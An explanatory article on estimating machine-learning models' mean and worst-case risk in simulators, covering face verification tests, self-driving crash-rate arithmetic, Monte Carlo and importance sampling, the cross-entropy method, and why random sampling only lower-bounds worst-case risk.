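# Estimating a model's mean and worst-case risk in a simulator

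## What is a model's risk, and why estimate it in a simulator?

A machine-learning model's risk is its expected loss on the inputs it will receive in use. The loss is a number that scores one output against the right answer, with lower scores for better outputs. Engineers usually estimate risk by running the model on a test set, a fixed collection of real examples with known answers, and averaging the losses. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the test set represents the inputs the model will receive. A test set of a few thousand portraits may include no face in deep shadow, and a record of ordinary driving will include very few crashes.

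Test inputs can also come from a simulator, a program that builds each input from parameters the tester chooses. Some simulators render human faces, for example, and others simulate motorway traffic. Testers use a simulator to estimate a model's mean risk, which is its average loss over the conditions in which it will work, and its worst-case risk, which is its highest expected loss under any single set of conditions that the simulator can produce.

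### A face verification model as the example

A face verification model decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) tested several such models on pairs of rendered images, one frontal and one in profile, of the same invented person. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It accepts the pair as one person if the similarity is above a cut-off, which was 0.298 for one of the networks. Since both images always show the same person, every rejection is an error. The test can therefore detect false rejections but not false acceptances, where the model takes two people for one.

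A convenient loss here is one minus the similarity. A pair with similarity 0.8 has a loss of 0.2, and the cut-off of 0.298 becomes a loss of 0.702. This is the misclassification threshold, T, above which the output counts as a failure. T is specific to the network, not the task. The cut-offs of the four networks in the study ranged from 0.237 to 0.298, so a pair with similarity 0.26 fails for one network and passes for another.

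A setting, written ρ, is one full choice of the simulator's parameters. In the larger of the face experiments, it consisted of 62 numbers: 30 for the shape of the face, 30 for its texture (skin colour and markings), and two for how far the head turns and tilts. A run is one simulated input generated at a setting and given to the model. For a system that acts over time, such as a self-driving car, a run is a whole episode of driving. The risk at a setting, r(ρ), is the model's expected loss over the runs that the setting can generate. Some simulators add randomness of their own, in sensor noise or in the choices of other drivers, and r(ρ) averages over it. When the setting fixes the input completely, r(ρ) is the loss on that one input. The failure region is the set of all settings whose risk exceeds the threshold T.

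Mean risk also depends on the test distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which the tester draws settings. Suppose a simulator has only two settings, a slight turn of the head and a full profile, and a model wrongly rejects 0.1% of the pairs generated at the first and 20% of those at the second (the numbers are invented). If a rejection counts as a loss of 1 and an acceptance as 0, the mean risk is 1.1% when one pair in twenty is a full profile and 10% when half of them are. The model is the same in both cases, and so is its worst-case risk of 20%. With this loss, the mean risk is also the failure probability, the chance that a run drawn from the test distribution is a failure. With a graded loss, the mean risk can rise while the failure probability stays the same. This happens, for example, if a model's similarities fall from 0.7 to 0.4 but the pairs are still accepted.

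### Real data and simulated data

Ruiz and colleagues set the real and the simulated world side by side in the same notation. Let x be an input, y its right answer, f the model and L the loss. In the real world a hidden variable ψ stands for everything that shapes the data: who is in the picture, the angle of view, the light, the camera. Given ψ, the world produces an example from the distribution p(x, y | ψ), and the risk at ψ is

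$$R(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p(x,y\mid\psi)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

If a is the distribution of ψ in actual use and A the set of all its possible values, then

$$\text{real mean risk}=\mathbb{E}_{\psi\sim a}\big[R(\psi)\big],\qquad \text{real worst-case risk}=\max_{\psi\in A}R(\psi).$$

The simulator has a distribution of its own, q(x, y | ρ), and the risk at a setting is

$$r(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q(x,y\mid\rho)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

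With D for the test distribution and C for the set of allowed settings,

$$\text{simulated mean risk}=\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim D}\big[r(\rho)\big],\qquad \text{simulated worst-case risk}=\max_{\rho\in C}r(\rho).$$

The formulas match line by line, but they differ in how much of each the tester can access. Ruiz and colleagues split ψ into ψ_k, the factors the tester knows about, and ψ_u, the factors nobody has identified. Head pose belongs to ψ_k, since software can measure it from a photograph. But knowing a factor doesn't mean the tester can control it. A tester who wants ten thousand photographs with the head at exactly 70 degrees and everything else unchanged will not find them. The unknown factors are harder to handle, because no one can record a factor that no one has thought of, let alone hold it fixed.

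A tester can estimate the real mean from a sample without understanding ψ, as long as the sample comes from the conditions of use. The real worst case is harder to estimate because the tester would have to vary ψ to search for the maximum, and they can't control ψ. In the simulator, the tester knows and chooses every component of ρ, so they can compute both quantities, or at least approximate them. However, the tester must also choose D and C. If D makes profile views rarer than they are at the airport gate, even a very precise simulated mean will describe different conditions from those at the gate.

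### Why testers cannot sample real inputs at will

Real examples are expensive because people have to collect and label each one. Ruiz and colleagues point out that most image datasets vary the lighting too little, and that a dataset with carefully controlled lighting would be expensive and slow to assemble, with no guarantee that it covered the full range. For machines that move, real-world tests can also be dangerous. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers cars, aircraft and robots, gives this danger during development as a main reason for testing in simulation.

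Rarity is another difficulty, and the classic calculation concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles these cars would have to cover to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone. Their benchmark was the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013.

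Suppose first that the cars have no fatal crash at all. If the true rate were F deaths per mile, the chance of covering n miles without one would be (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, the tester needs that chance to be down to 5%, which gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-F)}.$$

With F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and this is the lower bound. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, the tester must observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles. If the true improvement is 5%, it takes 215 billion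 miles.

The obstacle is the rarity of the event, not anything specific to driving. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the failure-free test for them requires only 3.9 million miles, which the fleet could drive in two months. Kalra and Paddock also conclude from the formula that a car's safety becomes harder to measure as the car gets safer.

Ten years later, one company is close to the lower bound: Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, on the Arizona news site tucson.com. The benchmark counts every death, regardless of fault. With one death, the RAND method requires roughly 435 million miles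 instead of 275 million, and each further death raises the requirement. Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* noted in September 2026. Injury rates take fewer miles to measure, as the arithmetic implies. The research institute of the US car insurers needed only about 50 million Waymo miles to find an injury-crash rate 81% below that of human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. But Waymo gathered its miles largely by running the service, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone could show before release.

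The RAND calculation is open to the objection that it starts from total ignorance. A safety researcher argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, that developers always take many precautions when building a car, so the useful question is how much the miles add to the confidence they already had. This approach seems right and more realistic. Even so, the researcher says that strong claims remain hard to prove through road testing and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. The evidence gathered before road testing therefore matters more, and simulation provides a large part of it. Kalra and Paddock themselves list virtual testing among the methods that should supplement driving, but warn that some uncertainty will remain.

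### What a simulator offers, and the limits

Simulated runs take little time. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a highway simulator that runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, and adding processors multiplies the speed. But building a simulator takes considerable work and requires real measurements. For example, the face model that Ruiz and colleagues used was built from 3,800 three-dimensional scans of human heads, and it may be unable to render faces unlike those scans.

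Simulated inputs don't need human annotation, because the tester knows what went into them. For example, two images rendered from the same shape and texture are labeled as the same person. This label is certain only within the simulation. At extreme settings, the renderer may produce two images that no human would recognize as the same person, and it is debatable whether a model that rejects the match has made a mistake.

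A tester can also vary one factor and hold the rest constant. Ruiz and colleagues fixed a face's shape, texture and expression and turned the head step by step from one full profile to the other, so any fall in similarity had to come from the turn. In real photographs, the light, the camera and the person's age would have changed too. This procedure misses failures that occur only when two or more factors combine, such as a particular jaw seen from a particular side.

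Finally, a simulated crash injures nobody, so the tester can search for crashes instead of avoiding them. This is safe only if the simulation is isolated from real systems, which is easy for a face renderer but much harder for a software agent with a network connection.

All of this is subject to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a model's behaviour in the simulator and in the corresponding real situation. Simulated inputs may not look or act like real ones, and the test distribution may also differ from the real one. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that they can estimate how people really drive, so they fitted their simulated drivers to recorded highway traffic.

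### How often, how badly, and whether at all

A tester with a simulator may want to know how often the model fails, which is its failure probability. If the size of the loss matters, the tester estimates the mean risk instead. Both quantities depend on the test distribution. Regulators and insurers need these estimates, and Corso and colleagues tie them to acceptance and certification.

The model's worst-case risk is the maximum of r(ρ) over all settings in C, the set the tester allows. This maximum depends on which settings are in C, but not on how likely they are under the test distribution, so a very rare setting counts as much as a common one. Corso and colleagues also describe a task that does use these probabilities, finding the most likely failure, which generally occurs at a different setting from the worst one.

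The least demanding of these questions is whether the model fails anywhere. Searching for an answer is called falsification, and the search stops once it finds one setting at which the model fails. Ruiz and colleagues chose this task, so they looked for any ρ whose risk exceeds T rather than for the global maximum.

Knowing one of these answers doesn't settle the others. One failing setting refutes the claim that the model never fails and gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. The mean risk can be low even if the model does terribly at some settings, as long as those settings are improbable. For example, one face network passed 99% of randomly drawn pairs but failed in 64 of 100 directed searches. A search that finds no failures doesn't by itself prove that there are none, since the failure region may be small and the search may have missed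 it.

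## How is mean risk estimated, and what if failures are rare?

To estimate mean risk, a tester draws settings at random from the test distribution, generates a run at each, scores the model's outputs and averages the scores. This is the Monte Carlo method: an average over a random sample stands in for the average over all possible settings. With one run at each of n settings, and ℓᵢ for the loss on run i, the estimate is

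$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i .$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true mean risk over many repetitions of the whole test. The typical error of a single estimate is the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the losses and n is the number of runs. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs. For a failure probability p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model fails in 5% of 1,000 runs, its estimated failure probability is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

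The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. A face with 62 parameters takes no more runs than a face with two, as long as the losses vary by the same amount.

### Many settings, one run each

In a simulator with no randomness of its own, a second run at the same setting repeats the first and adds nothing. Where runs do vary, the tester can try many settings once or fewer settings several times. Write τ² for the variance of r(ρ) from setting to setting under the test distribution, and σ² for the variance among runs at one setting, averaged over settings. The average of m runs at a setting equals r(ρ) plus noise with a variance of σ²/m on average. Averaging over n independent settings divides both parts by n:

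$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\underbrace{\frac{\tau^2}{n}}_{\text{between settings}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}}_{\text{within settings}} .$$

With a budget of B = nm runs, the within-setting part is σ²/B however the tester divides the runs. The between-setting part shrinks as n grows, so the best choice is n = B and m = 1, or one run per setting.

In a made-up example, a model fails in 10% of runs with a profile view and 0.1% of runs with a frontal view, and the test distribution contains equal shares of the two. The mean risk is 5.05%, τ² is 0.00245 and σ² is 0.0455. Testing a thousand settings with one run each gives a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. Testing ten settings with a hundred runs each takes the same number of runs but gives a standard error of 1.7 points, because a sample of ten settings can easily contain seven profile views instead of five. A tester who treats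 the runs from the ten settings as independent will wrongly report a standard error of 0.69 points.

The rule assumes that a new setting costs nothing extra. If preparing one costs c_s (loading a new city map, for instance) and each run costs c_r, minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

$$m=\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}} .$$

In the face example, when preparing a setting takes as much effort as a run, that comes to about four runs per setting. Estimating the risk at one particular setting, rather than the mean, also requires repeated runs at that setting.

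### The estimate belongs to the test distribution

The 5% in this example is the mean risk for an even mix of views. If profile views make up only 2% of the images in deployment, the same model has a mean risk of 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. A tester who quotes 5% for that deployment overstates the risk by a factor of about 17, no matter how many runs the estimate is based on.

The same problem arises in driving. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a traffic simulator, argues that crash rates from predefined test scenarios are unreliable because the scenarios don't occur in the proportions of natural traffic. A suite in which every third scenario is a sudden cut-in may find faults very well, but its crash count per mile is a poor estimate of the rate in natural traffic.

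If the tester knows both the test mix and the deployment mix, they can reweight the old runs instead of collecting new ones. Profile views were 50% of the even-mix test but are 2% of deployment, so each profile run gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each frontal run gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in deployment. The tester can also publish the two failure rates separately and let each user apply their own mix, which is probably better when the deployment mix is uncertain.

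### How many runs a rare failure takes

A standard error of 0.7 points is good enough for a failure probability of 5% and useless for one of 0.001%. For rare failures the relevant measure is the relative error, the standard error divided by p. For N runs it is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} .$$

When the failure probability p is small, estimating it with a relative error of ε takes N ≈ 1/(pε²) simulator runs. For example, if p = 0.00001, a relative error of 10% requires about ten million runs.

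Np is the expected number of failures in the sample, so the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, whether they occur in a thousand runs or a billion. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 96 deaths comes from the same calculation, since 95% confidence of being within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events.

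*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a typical case, in which the baseline controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. Observing one failure therefore takes about 2,800 simulated episodes on average, and observing a hundred takes about 280,000.

Whether so many runs are affordable depends on the simulator. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), 2,000 simulated merging manoeuvres with a commercial self-driving truck system took a little over 26 hours on one rented processor, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, ten million runs would take 15 years on one machine and cost around $157,000 at the paper's price of $1.20 an hour. A truck company could pay that once, but hardly after every software update.

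### When no run fails

If none of the N runs fails, the estimate of p is zero and so is the standard error formula, which would suggest perfect certainty. A more useful question is how large p could be without making the clean record surprising. The RAND formula for failure-free miles answers it when solved for the failure rate instead of the distance. With N runs in place of miles, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, it gives

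$$p=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in N runs can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure, p, is at most 3/N.

For example, Warner and colleagues simulated a truck that had to cope with a vehicle cutting in ahead of it while random noise distorted its perception of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 Monte Carlo runs. By the rule of three, its failure probability under that noise is at most 0.15%. If the true probability were 0.1%, there would still be a 13.5% chance of seeing no collisions in 2,000 runs. The team then let two search algorithms choose the noise. Both found collisions within 300 runs, one in 94.6% of its runs and the other in 3.1%. Neither percentage estimates the truck's failure probability, because the algorithms had learned to pick noise that causes collisions.

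A simple driver model that researchers often use in such studies collided in 40.1% of its Monte Carlo runs. For a system that fails this often, a few hundred ordinary runs are enough to estimate mean risk, and the methods in the rest of this section aren't needed.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing settings from a distribution that favours failures and then correcting for the distortion. The distribution the tester draws from is called the proposal. Write d(ρ) for the probability of a setting under the test distribution and g(ρ) for its probability under the proposal (for continuous parameters, both are densities). Each run gets the weight w = d/g, and the estimate is

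$$\hat\mu_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d(\rho_i)}{g(\rho_i)}\,\ell_i ,\qquad \rho_i\sim g .$$

A setting that the proposal makes ten times too common counts for a tenth. On average the two effects cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\!\left[\frac{d(\rho)}{g(\rho)}\,r(\rho)\right]=\sum_{\rho} g(\rho)\,\frac{d(\rho)}{g(\rho)}\,r(\rho)=\sum_\rho d(\rho)\,r(\rho)=\mu .$$

The cancellation requires g to be nonzero at every setting where failures can occur and the test distribution has nonzero probability. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) state this condition in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. The reweighting in the face test above was importance sampling with the even mix as the proposal.

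If each setting either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal draws only failing settings, in proportion to their probability under the test distribution, so that g(ρ) = d(ρ)/p inside the failure region and zero outside. Every run is then a failure with weight p, so a single run gives the exact answer. To write this proposal down, the tester would need to know which settings fail and the value of p, which the test is supposed to find. But the ideal is still a useful target for practical methods to approximate.

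When failures are partly random even at a fixed setting, the best proposal is less extreme. It draws each setting in proportion to d(ρ) times the square root of the chance of failure at that setting, a result included in Corso and colleagues' survey. For the face model in deployment, this proposal draws 17% profile views instead of 2%, which cuts the variance by just over half.

Shifting the sampling further towards failures makes the estimate worse. Suppose 99% of the runs use profile views. Failures become 33 times as frequent as under plain sampling, but the variance of the estimate is 32 times larger. The variance grows because frontal views are now only 1% of the runs but 98% of the deployment. Each therefore has a weight of 98, and one frontal failure in a thousand runs would add almost ten percentage points to the estimate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation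 of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that hitting failures more often doesn't by itself produce a better estimate. The number of failures found is therefore a poor measure of how well a proposal works.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from simulator runs. It needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure, not just whether it failed, and a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with a movable mean.

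1. Start with a proposal equal or close to the test distribution.
2. Draw a batch of settings from the current proposal, run them and rank the runs from most to least dangerous.
3. Set a provisional failure threshold so that a small fraction of the batch, say the worst 1%, counts as failing. If that threshold is already beyond the real one, use the real one.
4. Give each of these runs its weight d/g and refit the parameters of the family to the weighted runs. The result is the next proposal.
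5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the provisional threshold has reached the real one and the proposal has settled. Then freeze the proposal, draw a fresh sample and compute the weighted estimate.

The refitting in step 4 picks the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimising this divergence amounts to minimising a quantity called cross-entropy, which gives the method its name. The method needs the provisional threshold because the first batch will usually contain no real failures, which would leave nothing to fit.

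In an invented example with one parameter, x is the strength of a sideways gust on a car. Under the test distribution, x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the car leaves its lane whenever x is above 4. The failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs for a relative error of 10%. In the first learning batch of 1,000 runs, the worst 1% are the ten with x above roughly 2.33. Their average x is about 2.67, which becomes the proposal's mean for the second batch. In that batch, 9% of the gusts exceed 4, so the real failure threshold can be used, and the weighted average of x over those runs is about 4.23. With the proposal centred there, 59% of runs fail, and about 450 runs give a relative error of 10%. The whole estimate takes about 2,450 runs, including the two learning batches.

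That is a saving of more than a thousandfold, but the example is a very easy case for the method, with one parameter and one kind of failure. Real simulators have many more parameters, so the weight of a run is a product of many ratios and can easily be enormous or tiny. Delecki and colleagues note that unless the proposal is well designed, the variance of an importance-sampling estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem plain Monte Carlo doesn't have.

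### A highway simulator in 2018

The best-known early use of the method on a complete driving system is the highway study by O'Kelly and colleagues. Their simulator recreated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with six cars, including the one under test. Each setting specified the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 numbers that governed how the other drivers behaved, for a total of close to 500 dimensions.

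The study scored each run by its minimum time to collision. The time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if both kept their current speed and heading. It equals −r/ṙ, where r is the distance between them and ṙ is its rate of change. A run counts as dangerous if its score is at or below a threshold γ. The study measured r from the centre of the test car, so the time to collision stays above zero even in a crash, and the threshold doesn't cleanly separate crashes from near misses. In the study's example videos, one run with a minimum of 0.23 seconds is a crash and another with the same minimum isn't. The measure is also biased towards sideswipes, because the side of a car is closer to its centre than the bumper is.

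They tested two driving policies. One relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the other steered from rendered camera images. For the lidar policy, the estimated numbers of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, were these:

| Threshold γ | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
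| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

For the camera policy, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower, they had no large reference sample:

| Threshold γ | Plain sampling, 50,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 113 ± 46 | 58.7 ± 18.2 |
| 0.23 s | 206 ± 62 | 130 ± 29 |
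| 0.24 s | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 |
| 0.25 s | 675 ± 113 | 452 ± 135 |

At the rarest thresholds, the learned proposal gives clearly smaller standard errors for the same number of final runs. At 0.20 seconds, where dangerous runs are more common (almost two in a thousand), it has no advantage. The learned proposal is also easy to interpret. It placed the other cars so that they boxed in the test car, and it made the cars behind about 20% faster.

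O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain Monte Carlo. That figure compares the number of dangerous runs produced by the finished proposal and by plain sampling, and it leaves out the runs used to learn the proposal. For the lidar policy, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, half a million in total, before the 100,000 runs in the table. Counting those learning runs removes the speed-up in this experiment. With the same 600,000 runs, plain sampling would have had a standard error of about 4.6 per million at the 0.14-second threshold, against 8.9 for cross-entropy, and it would also have been more precise at the other three thresholds.

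Cross-entropy does better with the camera policy. Learning took 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, which brought the total to 70,000. Plain sampling with 70,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 39 per million at 0.22 seconds, against 18 for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy keeps its advantage at three of the four thresholds, where plain sampling would need three to six times as many runs to match it. O'Kelly and colleagues saw similar behaviour with as few as 100 runs per round, which would make learning a very small part of the total. The camera policy did benefit from the tuning they had done on the faster lidar simulations.

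Learning a proposal takes a fixed number of runs, so it is worthwhile only if the final sample is large enough. If learning takes K runs and the proposal reduces the variance per run by a factor k, importance sampling gives a lower variance than plain Monte Carlo with the same total number of runs once the final sample exceeds K/(k − 1). With half a million learning runs and k = 2.5, roughly the gain in the first row of the lidar table, that is about 330,000 final runs. With k = 10, it is about 56,000.

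### Failures that the proposal never visits

A proposal that concentrates on one kind of failure can miss another, which makes the estimate too low. In the gust example, suppose the car also leaves its lane on the other side whenever x is below −3.6. The true failure probability is now 19 in 100,000, mostly from that side. A proposal centred at 4.23 produces x below −3.6 less than once in a hundred trillion draws, so the tester will get an estimate near 3.2 in 100,000, about one sixth of the true value.

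The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all repetitions of the test would be correct. That average depends on repetitions in which a gust below −3.6 turns up with a huge weight and pushes the estimate far above the truth, and these are so rare that no tester will ever see one. Arief and colleagues prove the result for a case of exactly this shape, a normal distribution with a failure region on each side and a proposal aimed at one of them. More worryingly, their theorem also shows that the error the tester would compute from the sample stays small, because the runs all come from the same side and give similar results.

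The face model with 99% profile views behaves the same way on a smaller scale. In 99 out of 100 tests, a sample of 1,000 runs contains no frontal failure, and the tester reports about 0.20% ± 0.02%. The true value is 0.30%, five standard errors higher.

Delecki and colleagues tested estimation methods on a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright against random pushes. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and in ten million plain runs it fell about 2 times per 100,000. They gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated each test ten times. Their version of the cross-entropy method learned to push in only one direction, and its estimates averaged 54% too low. Those estimates had a spread of just 5 points, which could make them look reliable. Plain sampling had a spread of 99 points, about what the formula predicts for a sample with one expected failure, so its results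 were clearly imprecise.

The paper's own method, SPAIS, gave estimates that were 4% too low on average, which is within the error of the reference value. Its push at each time step depends on the pendulum's current state, so one proposal can push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right. On three further systems, including a ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, its average error was between 2% and 6%. SPAIS also reuses its learning runs in the final estimate, so it needs no runs beyond the 50,000.

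The highway results may show a slight version of the same problem. Seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates are lower than the corresponding plain estimates (using the large sample for the lidar policy), two of them by about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, and the eight comparisons aren't independent, because the thresholds overlap: every run below 0.14 seconds is also below 0.15. But if the proposals did miss some kinds of dangerous run, the small standard errors for the camera policy also make the method look better than it is.

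One precaution is to draw a fixed share ε of the settings from the test distribution and the rest from the learned proposal. No weight can then exceed 1/ε. In the face example with 99% profile views, drawing a tenth of the runs from the test distribution reduces the variance from 32 times that of plain sampling to 3 times. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* also builds a mixture into its proposal, to keep every scenario possible. The mixture limits how much a poor proposal can increase the variance, but failures that the proposal misses still appear only at their natural rate among the draws from the test distribution.

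Arief and colleagues compute an upper bound on the failure probability p instead of estimating p itself. They train a classifier on a first batch of runs to find a region that contains all the failures, and possibly some safe settings, then apply importance sampling to that region. If the classifier is poor, the bound is loose but still correct. This guarantee assumes that any setting more extreme than a failing one also fails, which is plausible for gusts of wind or how sharply another car brakes, but much less so for the shape of a face.

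Other testers have trained models to predict which settings will fail and built proposals from the predictions, an approach covered with the search methods below. Whatever the method, its estimate is worth checking independently. A tester can run plain Monte Carlo at an easier threshold, where failures are common enough to count, and see whether the two estimates agree there. Agreement doesn't prove that the proposal covers the rarest failures, but a clear disagreement is a good reason to distrust it.

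### Recent results on driving

The most substantial recent application to a whole driving system is *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026). It describes a two-part test for outside assessors who have no access to a car's software. One part resembles a driving exam, with set manoeuvres of varying difficulty. The other estimates a crash rate, using a simulation of ordinary traffic fitted to recorded driving as the test distribution. The simulator makes dangerous behaviour by the surrounding vehicles more frequent, and importance weights correct the crash rate for this change.

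In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive without human supervision within set conditions. They used both simulation and the university's test track. The system showed 6 of the exam's 14 competencies, and its estimated crash rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times that of the average human driver.

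The crash rate here is one in roughly 330 miles, so the result is a less severe test of importance sampling than it may seem. Plain simulation would produce a hundred crashes in about 33,000 miles, which is practical to simulate. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would need about 33 million miles, a thousand times as many, and the estimate would depend far more on the importance weights. It is still unclear whether the method stays accurate for a system that rarely crashes.

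The Michigan team also cites a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If this holds for the car under test, a proposal that mainly makes other drivers more aggressive could miss much of the car's real risk. The team's exam gives some protection against this because it covers normal situations as well as dangerous ones, though its score isn't a probability.

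In industry, some testers use multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. The tester finds the most dangerous tenth of the ordinary runs, makes small random changes to them to generate new runs, and repeats this until the runs are failures. Five steps can estimate a failure probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the runs at each step were independent, about 4,500 per step would give a relative error of 10%, for a total of 22,500 runs instead of the ten million that plain random sampling would need. In practice, each new run resembles the one it came from, so more runs are needed. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, said they already use similar techniques and named the large number of scenario parameters as a key limitation.

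## Why does random sampling seldom find the worst setting?

A sample that gives a precise estimate of the mean risk can still miss the worst-case risk by a wide margin. The worst-case risk is the maximum of r(ρ) over the allowed settings C. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw N settings at random, measure the risk at each and keep the largest value. Ruiz and colleagues mention this method when they define worst-case risk, but call it inefficient.

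We first assume that the tester learns r(ρ) exactly, without noise, at every setting they try. This is true of the face renderer, which has no randomness of its own.

### The largest sampled value is a lower bound

Every sampled setting belongs to C, so its risk can't exceed the maximum over C:

$$\max_{i=1,\dots,N} r(\rho_i)\;\le\;\max_{\rho\in C} r(\rho).$$

The sampled maximum equals the true maximum only if the sample includes a worst setting. More draws can raise the sampled maximum but never lower it. Repeating the test and averaging the results doesn't remove the error, because the sampled maximum is sometimes too low and never too high. The errors of a sample mean do average out to zero, since it is too high in some tests and too low in others.

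One of the face networks, for example, accepted all 1,000 pairs that Ruiz and colleagues generated from uniformly drawn settings, so its largest sampled loss was below the misclassification threshold. Directed searches still found settings where the loss exceeded that threshold.

The inequality holds however the tester chooses the settings, so a better search also gives only a lower bound. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, measured how far off such a bound can be. They studied image classifiers with defences against small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Two of these classifiers kept an accuracy of 75% under the searches used in the original evaluations, but a stronger search brought one below 10% and the other to zero. The classifiers were the same in both tests, so the earlier figures were high mostly because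 the original searches were weak.

### What N random settings guarantee

The sampled maximum does come with a guarantee, but it concerns the share of settings that are worse. If

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)},$$

then, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of all settings have a higher risk than the worst one in the sample.

To prove this, we rank all settings from worst to best and mark off the worst 1%. If at least one draw lands in that group, at most 1% of settings can be worse than the sampled maximum. The guarantee fails only if every draw misses the group. One draw misses with probability 0.99, so N independent draws all miss with probability 0.99ᴺ, which falls just below 5% at N = 299. For a general ε, the tester needs (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, and solving for N gives the formula.

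| Share of settings that may be worse (ε) | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes little more than twice as many settings, while making ε ten times smaller takes about ten times as many.

Kalra and Paddock used this formula for failure-free miles, but with a different interpretation. They fixed the event in advance (a fatal crash) and assumed that it never occurred. Here the tester takes the cut-off from the sample after seeing the results, and the guarantee still holds.

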